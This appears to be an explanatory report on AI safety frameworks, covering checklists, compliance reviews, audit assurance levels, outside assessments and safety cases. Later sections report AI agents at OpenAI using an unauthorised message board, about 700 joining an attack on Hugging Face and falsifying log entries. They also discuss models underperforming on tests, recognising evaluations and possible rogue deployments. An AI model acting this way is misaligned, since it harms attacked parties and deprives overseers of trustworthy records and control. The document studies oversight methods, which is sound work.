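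Box-ticking can also arise because an organisation keeps its formal policy separate from its daily work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. The expected procedures bring an organisation legitimacy and resources, whether or not they work.

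Standard procedures are hard to apply to work that varies from case to case. Enforcing them strictly would get in the way of the work, and inspecting closely would produce a public record of failures. So the organisation keeps the procedures but holds staff to them less closely. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of hospitals that try to ignore information on how many patients they cure. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies often cooperate, because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting.

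Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that such ceremony creates "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in the formal policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good or harm overall. Their theory is more useful for predicting where decoupling will occur than for estimating how common it is.

They expected decoupling where results are hard to appraise, such as in research and development units. Safety work at an AI company fits this description well, and governments, customers and rivals expect the company to have a framework. A decoupled framework might have its own office, training course and annual report, while the people who decide when a model is ready rarely read it.

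Auditors can encourage the same result. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that these demands are hard to reconcile with what audits can do. An auditor who cannot observe a result can still examine the system meant to produce it, and confirm that a policy exists, that somebody is responsible for it and that staff keep records. Organisations then make their work easier to audit without necessarily making it better. For example, if an auditor can't tell whether a model is safe and reads the safety committee's minutes instead, the company has a reason to improve the minutes.

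Criticism of this kind has not stopped auditing from growing. Power observes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that the desire for legitimacy explains fairly well why organisations adopt doubtful practices, but not why those practices persist and expand. He looks for the answer in the audit trail, the records people leave so that others can check their work later. The company whose section 404 audits grew longer under an unchanged standard may be an example of such growth. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a further reason to check only the records.

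### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgery is a good place to test whether a checklist improves results, because hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity and whether the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

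*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Hospitals around the world adopted checklists soon afterwards. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, and found no significant improvement in deaths or complications.

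| | Eight-hospital study, 2009 | Ontario study, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| How hospitals introduced the list | A local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | Varied; no required team training |
| Evidence on complications | Data sheets from trained collectors or surgical teams | Administrative health records |
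| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Evidence that teams followed the list | Patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported their own compliance, typically by having a coordinator record whether each team had completed the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers Harvard patient safety expert Lucian Leape's editorial on the study. As the headline suggests, such figures are hard to believe. At a Dutch hospital that made the list mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

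The odds of death at the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole list. Doing the checks properly may explain this, but teams may also skip items when a patient is close to death and there is no time. Urbach and colleagues think this sort of selection probably explains much of the higher death rate among patients whose teams didn't finish the list.

Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the list without enough training. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme, so any difference was in its quality or intensity.

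The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the list or had a separate comparison group. People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room. This makes the effect a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the surgical teams knew about the study either way.

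At one of the eight hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients receiving the six tracked steps hardly changed (94.1% before the list and 94.2% after). The list also required team introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not track. These may have helped, and so may the extra attention.

Finally, Ontario had less room to improve. Its death rate started at less than half that of the eight hospitals, partly because 61% of the procedures were on patients who did not stay overnight. In the 2009 study's four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they are strong evidence against a halving of deaths across the province but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

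These two studies can't establish which explanation is right, and several may be partly true. Box-ticking is plausible, but nobody watched enough Ontario operations to confirm it. Whatever the cause, a health official who looked only at the compliance figures would have expected a much larger improvement than the province got.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The closest test in AI comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

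The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial and gender group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6.

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the audit rule. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law creates no further duty when an audit finds a disparity, though older laws against discrimination still apply. The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit of the tool alone could miss unfair decisions by recruiters who use its scores selectively.

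Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have ignored the law, not used such tools, or decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition. An outsider cannot tell which, so the researchers called the result null compliance.

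The city's own enforcement was little better at finding violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city agency enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had checked the postings of 32 employers and found one problem. State auditors checked the same postings and found at least 17. The city also misrouted 75% of the calls the auditors made to test how it handled complaints. The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

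If the one problem the agency found was among the auditors' 17, the agency missed at least 16 that a more careful reader could find in the same material. A pass from the agency was therefore weak evidence that an employer had complied.

None of this shows whether hiring became fairer. The students and the Comptroller's auditors examined postings and enforcement, and nobody compared the treatment of candidates before and after the law. Many employers did not even complete the required paperwork. Among those that did, the law gave the public no way to tell whether an employer had fixed a biased tool or had published its ratio and kept using the tool unchanged.

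### The case for lists

It is easy to forget a step in a long procedure, and a checklist can prevent that. Suppose a procedure has 19 steps and a competent team forgets each one 1% of the time. If the lapses are independent, the chance of forgetting at least one is 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%. A checklist that cut the chance of forgetting each step to 0.1% would lower the chance of forgetting at least one to about 2%.

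In the 2009 surgical study, the formal requirement changed the daily work, which is the opposite of decoupling. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time, when they needed them, rose from 56.1% to 82.6%. The share of teams that confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud rose from 54.4% to 92.3%. At three hospitals, the checklist also led staff to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

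A list also helps people resist pressure when making a decision. A nurse reading from a checklist can ask whether the patient has had antibiotics without challenging the surgeon's competence. Similarly, a tester who wants another week just before a launch must persuade an executive that the test is worth the delay, but if the framework already requires the test, the executive has to explain why the company should skip it. The company may still skip the test, but more people will notice.

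Specific items also make a breach easy to see. When xAI released a model that had scored above the company's own limit for lying, critics could compare the score with the limit, which a vague clause about honesty would not have allowed. A company that replaces its list with a general duty to use good judgement loses this advantage and may still end up box-ticking. The official inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft found that even a written safety argument had become a paperwork exercise.

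### When lists work

A checklist is most useful when people already know which steps matter. Surgeons know that antibiotics prevent infections, so the main risk is that somebody forgets them. When people don't know all the hazards in advance, the greatest danger may be something that nobody thought to list, and staff may treat a completed checklist as a reason to stop looking.

It also matters whether anyone can observe the result. If a hospital completes its lists and infections stay high, somebody can notice and ask which item is failing. Because Ontario already had the records, researchers there could discover that deaths had barely changed. When nobody can see the result, a useless item may stay on a list for years because nobody can show that it is useless. A checker will also have little to examine except whether staff completed the list.

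A checklist has more effect when the people doing the work use it while they can still change what they do. A surgical team that reads the items aloud before the first cut can still give the missing antibiotics, whereas a compliance officer who fills in the same list the next morning can only record that the patient did not get them. The surgical studies support this only indirectly, because they did not compare these two uses.

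These conditions don't always occur together. A bank may know exactly which steps protect its customers' money and still fail to notice a skilled thief. A list can then work well if someone tests the steps directly, for instance by trying to make a payment without the second signature. But if nobody knows the steps and nobody can observe the result, even conscientious staff will find box-ticking hard to avoid.

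### Three items from a framework

A security control is the easiest of these items to put on a list. For example, a company might require two authorised employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. Security engineers know why the step matters, and software can block the copy until both employees have approved it. The list is then part of the daily work, and nobody can mark the step as done without doing it.

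A company can only partly tell whether a security control works, because a thief who gets around it may leave no trace. But the company can hire people to try to steal a harmless file with the same protections. If they succeed by a route the control does not cover, the company can add an item to its checklist. An auditor should therefore look at recent attempts to defeat the control as well as the written policy, because requiring two approvals adds little protection if the second employee approves every request without reading it.

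Checklists are only partly suited to dangerous-capability tests. Some of the steps are known, and testers under pressure can forget or skip them. A list can require testers to record which version of the model they tested, how many hours they spent, which tools the model could use and whether they switched off its safeguards. These records would have exposed the weakness of Company B's afternoon with six volunteers, but not that of Company D's long and careful trial, which tested the wrong ability.

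A company can test its own procedure for finding dangerous abilities. One team could secretly train a model to have a harmless ability that is about as hard to detect as a dangerous one, and another team could try to find it using the usual procedure. If the second team fails, the procedure needs work, even if the team completed every item on its checklist. Success would be reassuring about abilities of that kind, but less so about dangers that neither team had imagined. The company would also need to give testers some time to work without a checklist, and keep that time free when reviewers ask for more items.

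Whether a model is aligned is the judgement least suited to a checklist, because researchers do not know a set of steps that would establish it. Alignment is also hard to observe, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A model could pass 40 tests of honesty and obedience, and its developers would still not know how it would act given a real opportunity to deceive them.

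A checklist can still protect the process used to reach the judgement. It can require that the company tests the same version it releases, that testers look for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, and that anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can object in writing. A compliance reviewer could confirm all of this. But somebody must weigh the evidence, and a form that ends with a box marked "aligned" would encourage staff to give an answer that the tests cannot support. A better form would leave space for the reasons, including what evidence would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

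## Reviews and audits with inside access

A reviewer or auditor with inside access has evidence that the public lacks, but must still choose what to examine and whom to believe. Someone must also decide what happens if the company has broken its commitments. Homewood and colleagues examined these choices for compliance reviews in 2025. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews, but Homewood's team found no practical guidance on how to conduct one.

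### Six choices in a compliance review

The team poses six questions for a company to settle in advance and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. A company can choose a different level for each question.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
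| What do they examine? | Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural and procedural information, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public learns the overall result; customers, industry bodies and governments get a summary | The public gets a summary; customers, industry bodies and governments get more detail |
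| What follows a bad result? | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would be hard to fail, because the accountants would only compare organisation charts and board minutes with an often loosely worded framework. A company that had never run its promised biological weapons trial could pass, because nobody would ask for the report on the trial, let alone the computer logs. Homewood's team accepts that such evidence gives limited assurance, and thinks leading companies could manage either of the first two versions at a first attempt. The minimalist version may be a useful rehearsal, but it is an easy review in the sense of the earlier probability example, and a company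 that advertises it will reassure people even though they have learned almost nothing from it.

A good reviewer must understand both auditing and frontier models, and few organisations do. Homewood's team rates the Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on compliance work, risk management and confidentiality but low on AI expertise. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review. Pairing the two fills both gaps, although it costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for the verdict. It also doesn't increase the number of experts, so if five developers want a review in the same spring, the evaluators may not have enough staff.

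Giving reviewers deeper access exposes more of a company's secrets. A reviewer who reads the company's security procedures learns its weaknesses, and that information may be easier to steal from the reviewer than from the company. Homewood's team cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers have also targeted METR, which evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one group stole a key that let it run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May another group probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive.

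Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the most sensitive files on their own premises, logging every file a reviewer opens and giving each reviewer only the access they need. Banks and cloud computing companies routinely let private firms review their security. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to refuse access instead of controlling it carefully.

Interviews can reveal how people really work, as long as staff are willing to talk. Homewood's team lists several reasons they might not be. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. A record showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also help prove negligence in court.

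Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow would help. The team also suggests paying bonuses for compliance and penalising breaches, but this could backfire, because an employee who would lose a bonus by reporting a breach has another reason to keep quiet.

Finally, a review matters more if a bad result can stop the company from acting. Under the two stronger versions, the company decides beforehand which areas are key and which actions, such as a release, it will hold back. Homewood's team notes that a company may want to agree with a finding before it delays anything. This leaves a large loophole, because a company in a hurry could dispute the finding until after the launch. Naming someone in advance to settle such disputes would help close it.

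### From a clause to controls

Reviewers can't judge compliance until someone decides what counts as complying. The method that takes the least work is to grade the company on each sentence of its framework as written. The public can easily follow the results, but the company will get generous grades on loosely worded sentences. For example, if it promises to seek outside feedback on a report, one email to one professor might be enough.

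The most elaborate method is a process maturity framework, which describes up to five stages for each process. If a company promises to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, at the first stage it makes few forecasts or none, at the third it makes them consistently and managers use them, and at the fifth they are as accurate as those of the best forecasters. The company picks a target stage, often the third. Homewood's team thinks this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several stages when only one determines whether it complies.

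Audits in finance and technology commonly use controls instead. Suppose a company's framework contains this clause: "Before we release a new model, we will test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will not release it until suitable safeguards are in place." The company could turn the clause into four controls.

| Control | Owner | Record | Reviewer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
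| A biologist from outside the product team approves the trial's design before the trial starts | Head of biosecurity | Signed and dated design, with reasons | Compare the date with that of the first session, and ask the biologist what they changed |
| Testers run the trial on the exact version due for release | Head of model testing | Log containing the model's digital fingerprint | Match the fingerprint to that of the released model |
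| Release software blocks any model that lacks the safety lead's approval | Release engineering manager | Automatic log of approvals and blocked attempts | Try to release a harmless dummy model without approval |
| Filters run on every route by which customers reach the model | Head of safeguards | History of filter settings | Use an ordinary customer account to send harmless requests that the filters should block |

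A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them. With these controls, a company that never ran the trial would have to forge a log that matched the released model. A company that wanted to run the trial with six volunteers for one afternoon would need a biologist willing to sign off on it. The reviewer also tests two of the controls directly instead of relying on written records.

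But the company could pass every test and still fail in several ways:

- The trial measures the wrong ability, and the biologist has the same blind spot as the testers.
- The model performs below its real ability during the trial, so the log shows a complete test and a reassuring score.
- Staff use a dangerous model inside the company for months. The clause applies only to releases.
- The company calls a major update an improvement to an existing model, so nobody starts the procedure.
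- The filters are running, but a determined user can get around them.
- Somebody with access to the logs has changed them.

Better drafting would fix some of these failures. The company could extend the clause to internal use, define a new model by how much its test scores have risen, and store logs where the testing team can't edit them. The first two failures are harder to fix, because an additional signature wouldn't reveal that everyone had misunderstood the danger. An expert has to examine the trial itself and judge whether it could have detected what it was meant to detect.

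Homewood's team gives its own example of a set of controls, which shows how easily they can become box-ticking again. The objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The five controls are two designated monitors, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. A reviewer marks each one yes or no, so a company could score five out of five while its safety case was badly out of date. Asking the monitors when they last changed the safety case, and why, would reveal more.

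### Auditing the whole company

A compliance review checks a company against its own promises, so it misses whatever those promises leave out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader check in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its conduct with regulations, industry best practices and its own policies. This would combine a compliance review with part of an adequacy review. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

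The audits would also cover the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of its developer. A company's best-known model may be well controlled while an internal tool has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may change a filter or connect the model to new software the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly.

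Brundage's team defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
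| AAL-2, moderate | Months; they see some of the workings of key systems, samples of logs and decision records, and interview staff | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; they have full access to every model and may examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
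| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams inspect hardware and buildings at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The team recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and wants the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-1 audit is a useful independent test of a model, but it reveals little about whether the company follows its safety framework. Auditors at this level largely take the company's word for what it does, so they may not notice that its daily practice departs from its documents. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and can confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model.

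The higher levels could not yet be achieved when Brundage's team wrote. To detect undisclosed training runs, AAL-3 auditors would need a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, which is technically difficult to produce. They would also need full access to models that the company must protect from theft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator and a developer keep their secrets from each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors.

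AAL-4 adds physical checks on the chips and tamper-evident records across all of a company's computers. Governments would probably have to take part. The team thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but it called both dates uncertain.

Another constraint is that many of the experts who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The paper proposes barring them from leading an audit of a company they part-own but letting them contribute if they disclose their holdings. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could conduct these audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. However, they are frank about what the lower levels miss, which counts in their favour.

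That frankness is also the main protection against false reassurance. Under the proposal, every audit report would state its level, its exclusions and any access the company refused. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. A headline reading only "independent audit finds no problems" would still mislead people, but a journalist could check the audit's level to see how thoroughly the auditors had been able to investigate.

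### What an outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, sorts outside assessments into three categories by purpose. The categories would apply to the biological weapons example as follows.

- **Confirmation** checks the company's own work. Assessors might rerun part of the trial, examine whether its tasks measure dangerous ability or only general knowledge of biology, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. METR (2026) did work of this last kind when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.
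- **Robustness** means that assessors apply methods of their own. They might design a different trial or attack the model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** adds skills or staff that the company lacks, for instance by bringing in biologists to help design its trial.

Confirmation would probably reveal that a trial never took place or lasted a single afternoon. An independent trial is more likely to reveal that a long, careful trial tested the wrong ability. Supplementation may improve the original trial more than either, but nobody is then checking the work, because the biologists are helping with it. A system card that credits "outside experts" could mean any of the three, so it should specify what the experts did.

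The Forum and Brundage's team differ mainly on access and control. Brundage's team wants access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical public. The Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and it lets developers decide when to bring them in and how far the work should go. It also accepts that suitably independent company staff can conduct some open-ended assessments, whereas Brundage's team considers internal auditors insufficient by themselves.

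Developers reasonably worry that each additional assessor with a copy of a secret makes a leak more likely. But the company is poorly placed to judge what an assessor needs to see, because an assessor who receives only the files that the safety team thought relevant is unlikely to find a danger that the team overlooked. The better answer, from Brundage's team, is to increase access and security together as the stakes rise.

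The Forum explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its report, so a company could commission all three kinds of assessment without anyone checking whether it had followed its framework. Both groups agree that the field has few qualified assessors and no settled standards, which makes the results of different assessments hard to compare.

### METR's industry-wide report

METR has tried several forms of inside access. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. Such a checklist is useful because it commits the company to specific statements that an employee or later investigator could contradict. But METR still had to rely on OpenAI's answers, much as an AAL-1 auditor would.

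Later that year, METR (2025) announced a more ambitious plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each participating company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The first Frontier Risk Report came out in May 2026 and covered February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models.

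METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) deployed inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". In a rogue deployment, agents operate autonomously without people knowing about it. METR itself calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The report also covered how companies use models they have not released, which public documents rarely reveal.

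The conclusion concerns risk across the companies and does not establish that any of them broke its framework. A company could have kept every promise and still been running agents of this kind. The finding is also qualified by the word "plausibly", and having the ability and motive to do something is different from doing it. The report is most useful for checking whether the frameworks are adequate. If a company's framework does not cover agents used only internally, METR's finding is a strong reason to add them. METR lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

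### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives a better idea of the work involved. In late July and August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

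No small team could have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript. Reading them all would take about 195,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That amount, which excludes the investigators' time, is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

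The AI agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so they could make malicious behaviour sound reasonable. The investigators checked what they could, but the agents had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did this work, was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

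METR estimates that agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts used as evidence. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Auditors have always had to worry that staff might alter records, but now they also have to worry that the system under investigation might alter them.

Repeated visits gave the investigators much more complete data. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the message board but did not attack. After METR pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace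 each to its author. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and locked it after the attack. They also had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigation therefore established much about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had complied with its Preparedness Framework. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data.

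OpenAI could have refused all of this, and as Platformer notes, nothing required the company to make so much detail public. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though METR said that the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions.

### Between annual reviews

An annual review leaves most of the year's decisions unexamined. Staff know when the reviewers are coming, and the verdict may be out of date within weeks. Sampling, unannounced checks and continuous monitoring each address some of these problems.

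Random sampling makes it harder for a company to show reviewers only its best work. Suppose a company changes its models 40 times in a year and skips a required test four times. If the company chooses ten changes for the reviewer to examine, it can leave out those four. If the reviewer picks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one skipped test is about 70%. But if the company skipped the test only once, the chance falls to 25%. A random sample can therefore reveal repeated lapses but will often miss a single serious one. Reviewers should examine every release of a high-risk model and sample the rest.

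Even a random sample covers only the records the company admits to having. This is why Brundage's team puts so much weight on accounting for computing power, which might reveal a model missing from the list.

Unannounced checks address what Homewood's team calls "review-time behavior", when employees change their habits around an expected review. Scheduling reviews around model releases can make staff most careful when it matters most, but does little for safeguards that must work all year. If a company's filters were off one day in ten, the company could easily have them running on the day of an announced visit, but 12 checks on random days would have a 72% chance of catching the problem.

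Brundage's team reserves regular unannounced inspections for AAL-4, where they involve buildings and hardware. Simpler unannounced checks could start much sooner. A reviewer can, without notice, send test requests from a customer account or ask to see the release software block a dummy model. These checks cost much less than a full audit, though the company has to agree in advance to allow them.

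Continuous monitoring shortens the time between a failure and its discovery. If a safeguard fails at a random moment and nobody notices until the next annual review, it will have been off for six months on average. With monthly checks the average is about two weeks, and an automatic alarm might go off within minutes. Brundage's team proposes matching the method to how fast each subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing subjects such as safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the settings and behaviour of deployed models.

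Software can reliably record that a filter is off, but judging whether an agent has misbehaved is much harder. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) tested several models on transcripts that people had already labelled. With false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. The 80% figure may not hold in real use, because researchers had typically produced those cases by instructing a model to underperform.

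Those rates are less impressive when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts and 1,000 of them contain misconduct. A monitor that catches 80% will flag 800 of these, along with about 50,000 innocent ones, so people would read more than 60 flagged transcripts for each real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suitable where an auditor must catch almost every instance. A company can reduce the workload by having a second, more careful model review the flagged transcripts, although the second model may share the first one's blind spots.

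Someone also has to decide what happens when monitoring detects a change. Brundage's team wants an audit's conclusions to lapse, or drop to a lower level of assurance, once the facts behind them have materially changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material. A developer that updates its models each week would almost never hold a valid certificate if every adjustment counted. But if only major releases counted, it could keep its certificate while making small changes until the auditors' findings no longer described the model.

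## Written safety arguments in place of lists

A developer can settle part of that question in advance by stating which changes would invalidate its conclusions. It has to do this when it writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Companies in nuclear energy, offshore oil, aviation and rail already write safety cases, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In some industries, including petrochemicals, the company must submit its safety case to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). The company then has to show that its system is safe, whereas under a list of rules it only has to show that it followed them.

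### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, the conclusion the company wants readers to accept. Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports each sub-claim. The company also states its assumptions and the conditions under which the case stops holding.

Before writing a safety argument, the company must decide exactly what its claims cover. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody addresses some of the risks the company is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the company has to answer for risks it cannot control. The engineers also specify the environment the system will operate in, because a machine that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another.

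*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines the main arguments an AI developer can make. The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer could argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for instance, can no longer make the simplest argument about Astra's cyber abilities because it has classified them as Critical.

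Here is an invented example of the simplest argument. A company wants to offer a small model, M, as a customer service assistant. Customers will type questions into a chat window. M can write code but not run it.

| Part | What the company writes | How a reviewer could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In this setting, M does not significantly help an amateur break into a business's network | The company has not said how much help would be significant |
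| Sub-claim on coverage | An amateur would need help to find a flaw, to write code that exploits it, or to spread from the first computer to others | Amateurs also get in by tricking employees into revealing passwords |
| Sub-claim on ability | M cannot usefully help with any of these steps; it failed all 30 test tasks for each | Thirty tasks are too few to rule out occasional success |
| Sub-claim on effort | Two specialists spent three weeks trying to get the best out of M | Attackers will have months |
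| Assumption | Customers cannot connect M to software that runs code | They can copy the code and run it themselves |
| Conditions | The case lapses after six months, or sooner if the company changes M or gives it new tools | Somebody could publish a better way of prompting M without the company changing anything |

The objection about tricking employees is the most serious. M can write a fluent email that appears to come from the IT department, so the company could have reported every test result accurately and still be wrong about the risk. The company could respond by testing M on such emails, adding a filter, or narrowing its top claim to technical break-ins. The narrower claim would be easier to defend but would no longer be enough to justify releasing the model.

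To see why the number of tasks matters, suppose M could find the flaw in 9.5% of networks. It would still fail all 30 tasks about one time in 20, so the company could have missed an ability of that size. An amateur who used M against 20 networks would then have an 86% chance of finding a flaw in at least one. If M had failed 300 tasks instead, the highest success rate the company could have missed at the same one-in-20 odds would be about 1%, and the amateur's chance would be 18%. A reviewer could therefore ask for more tasks without disputing any of the existing results.

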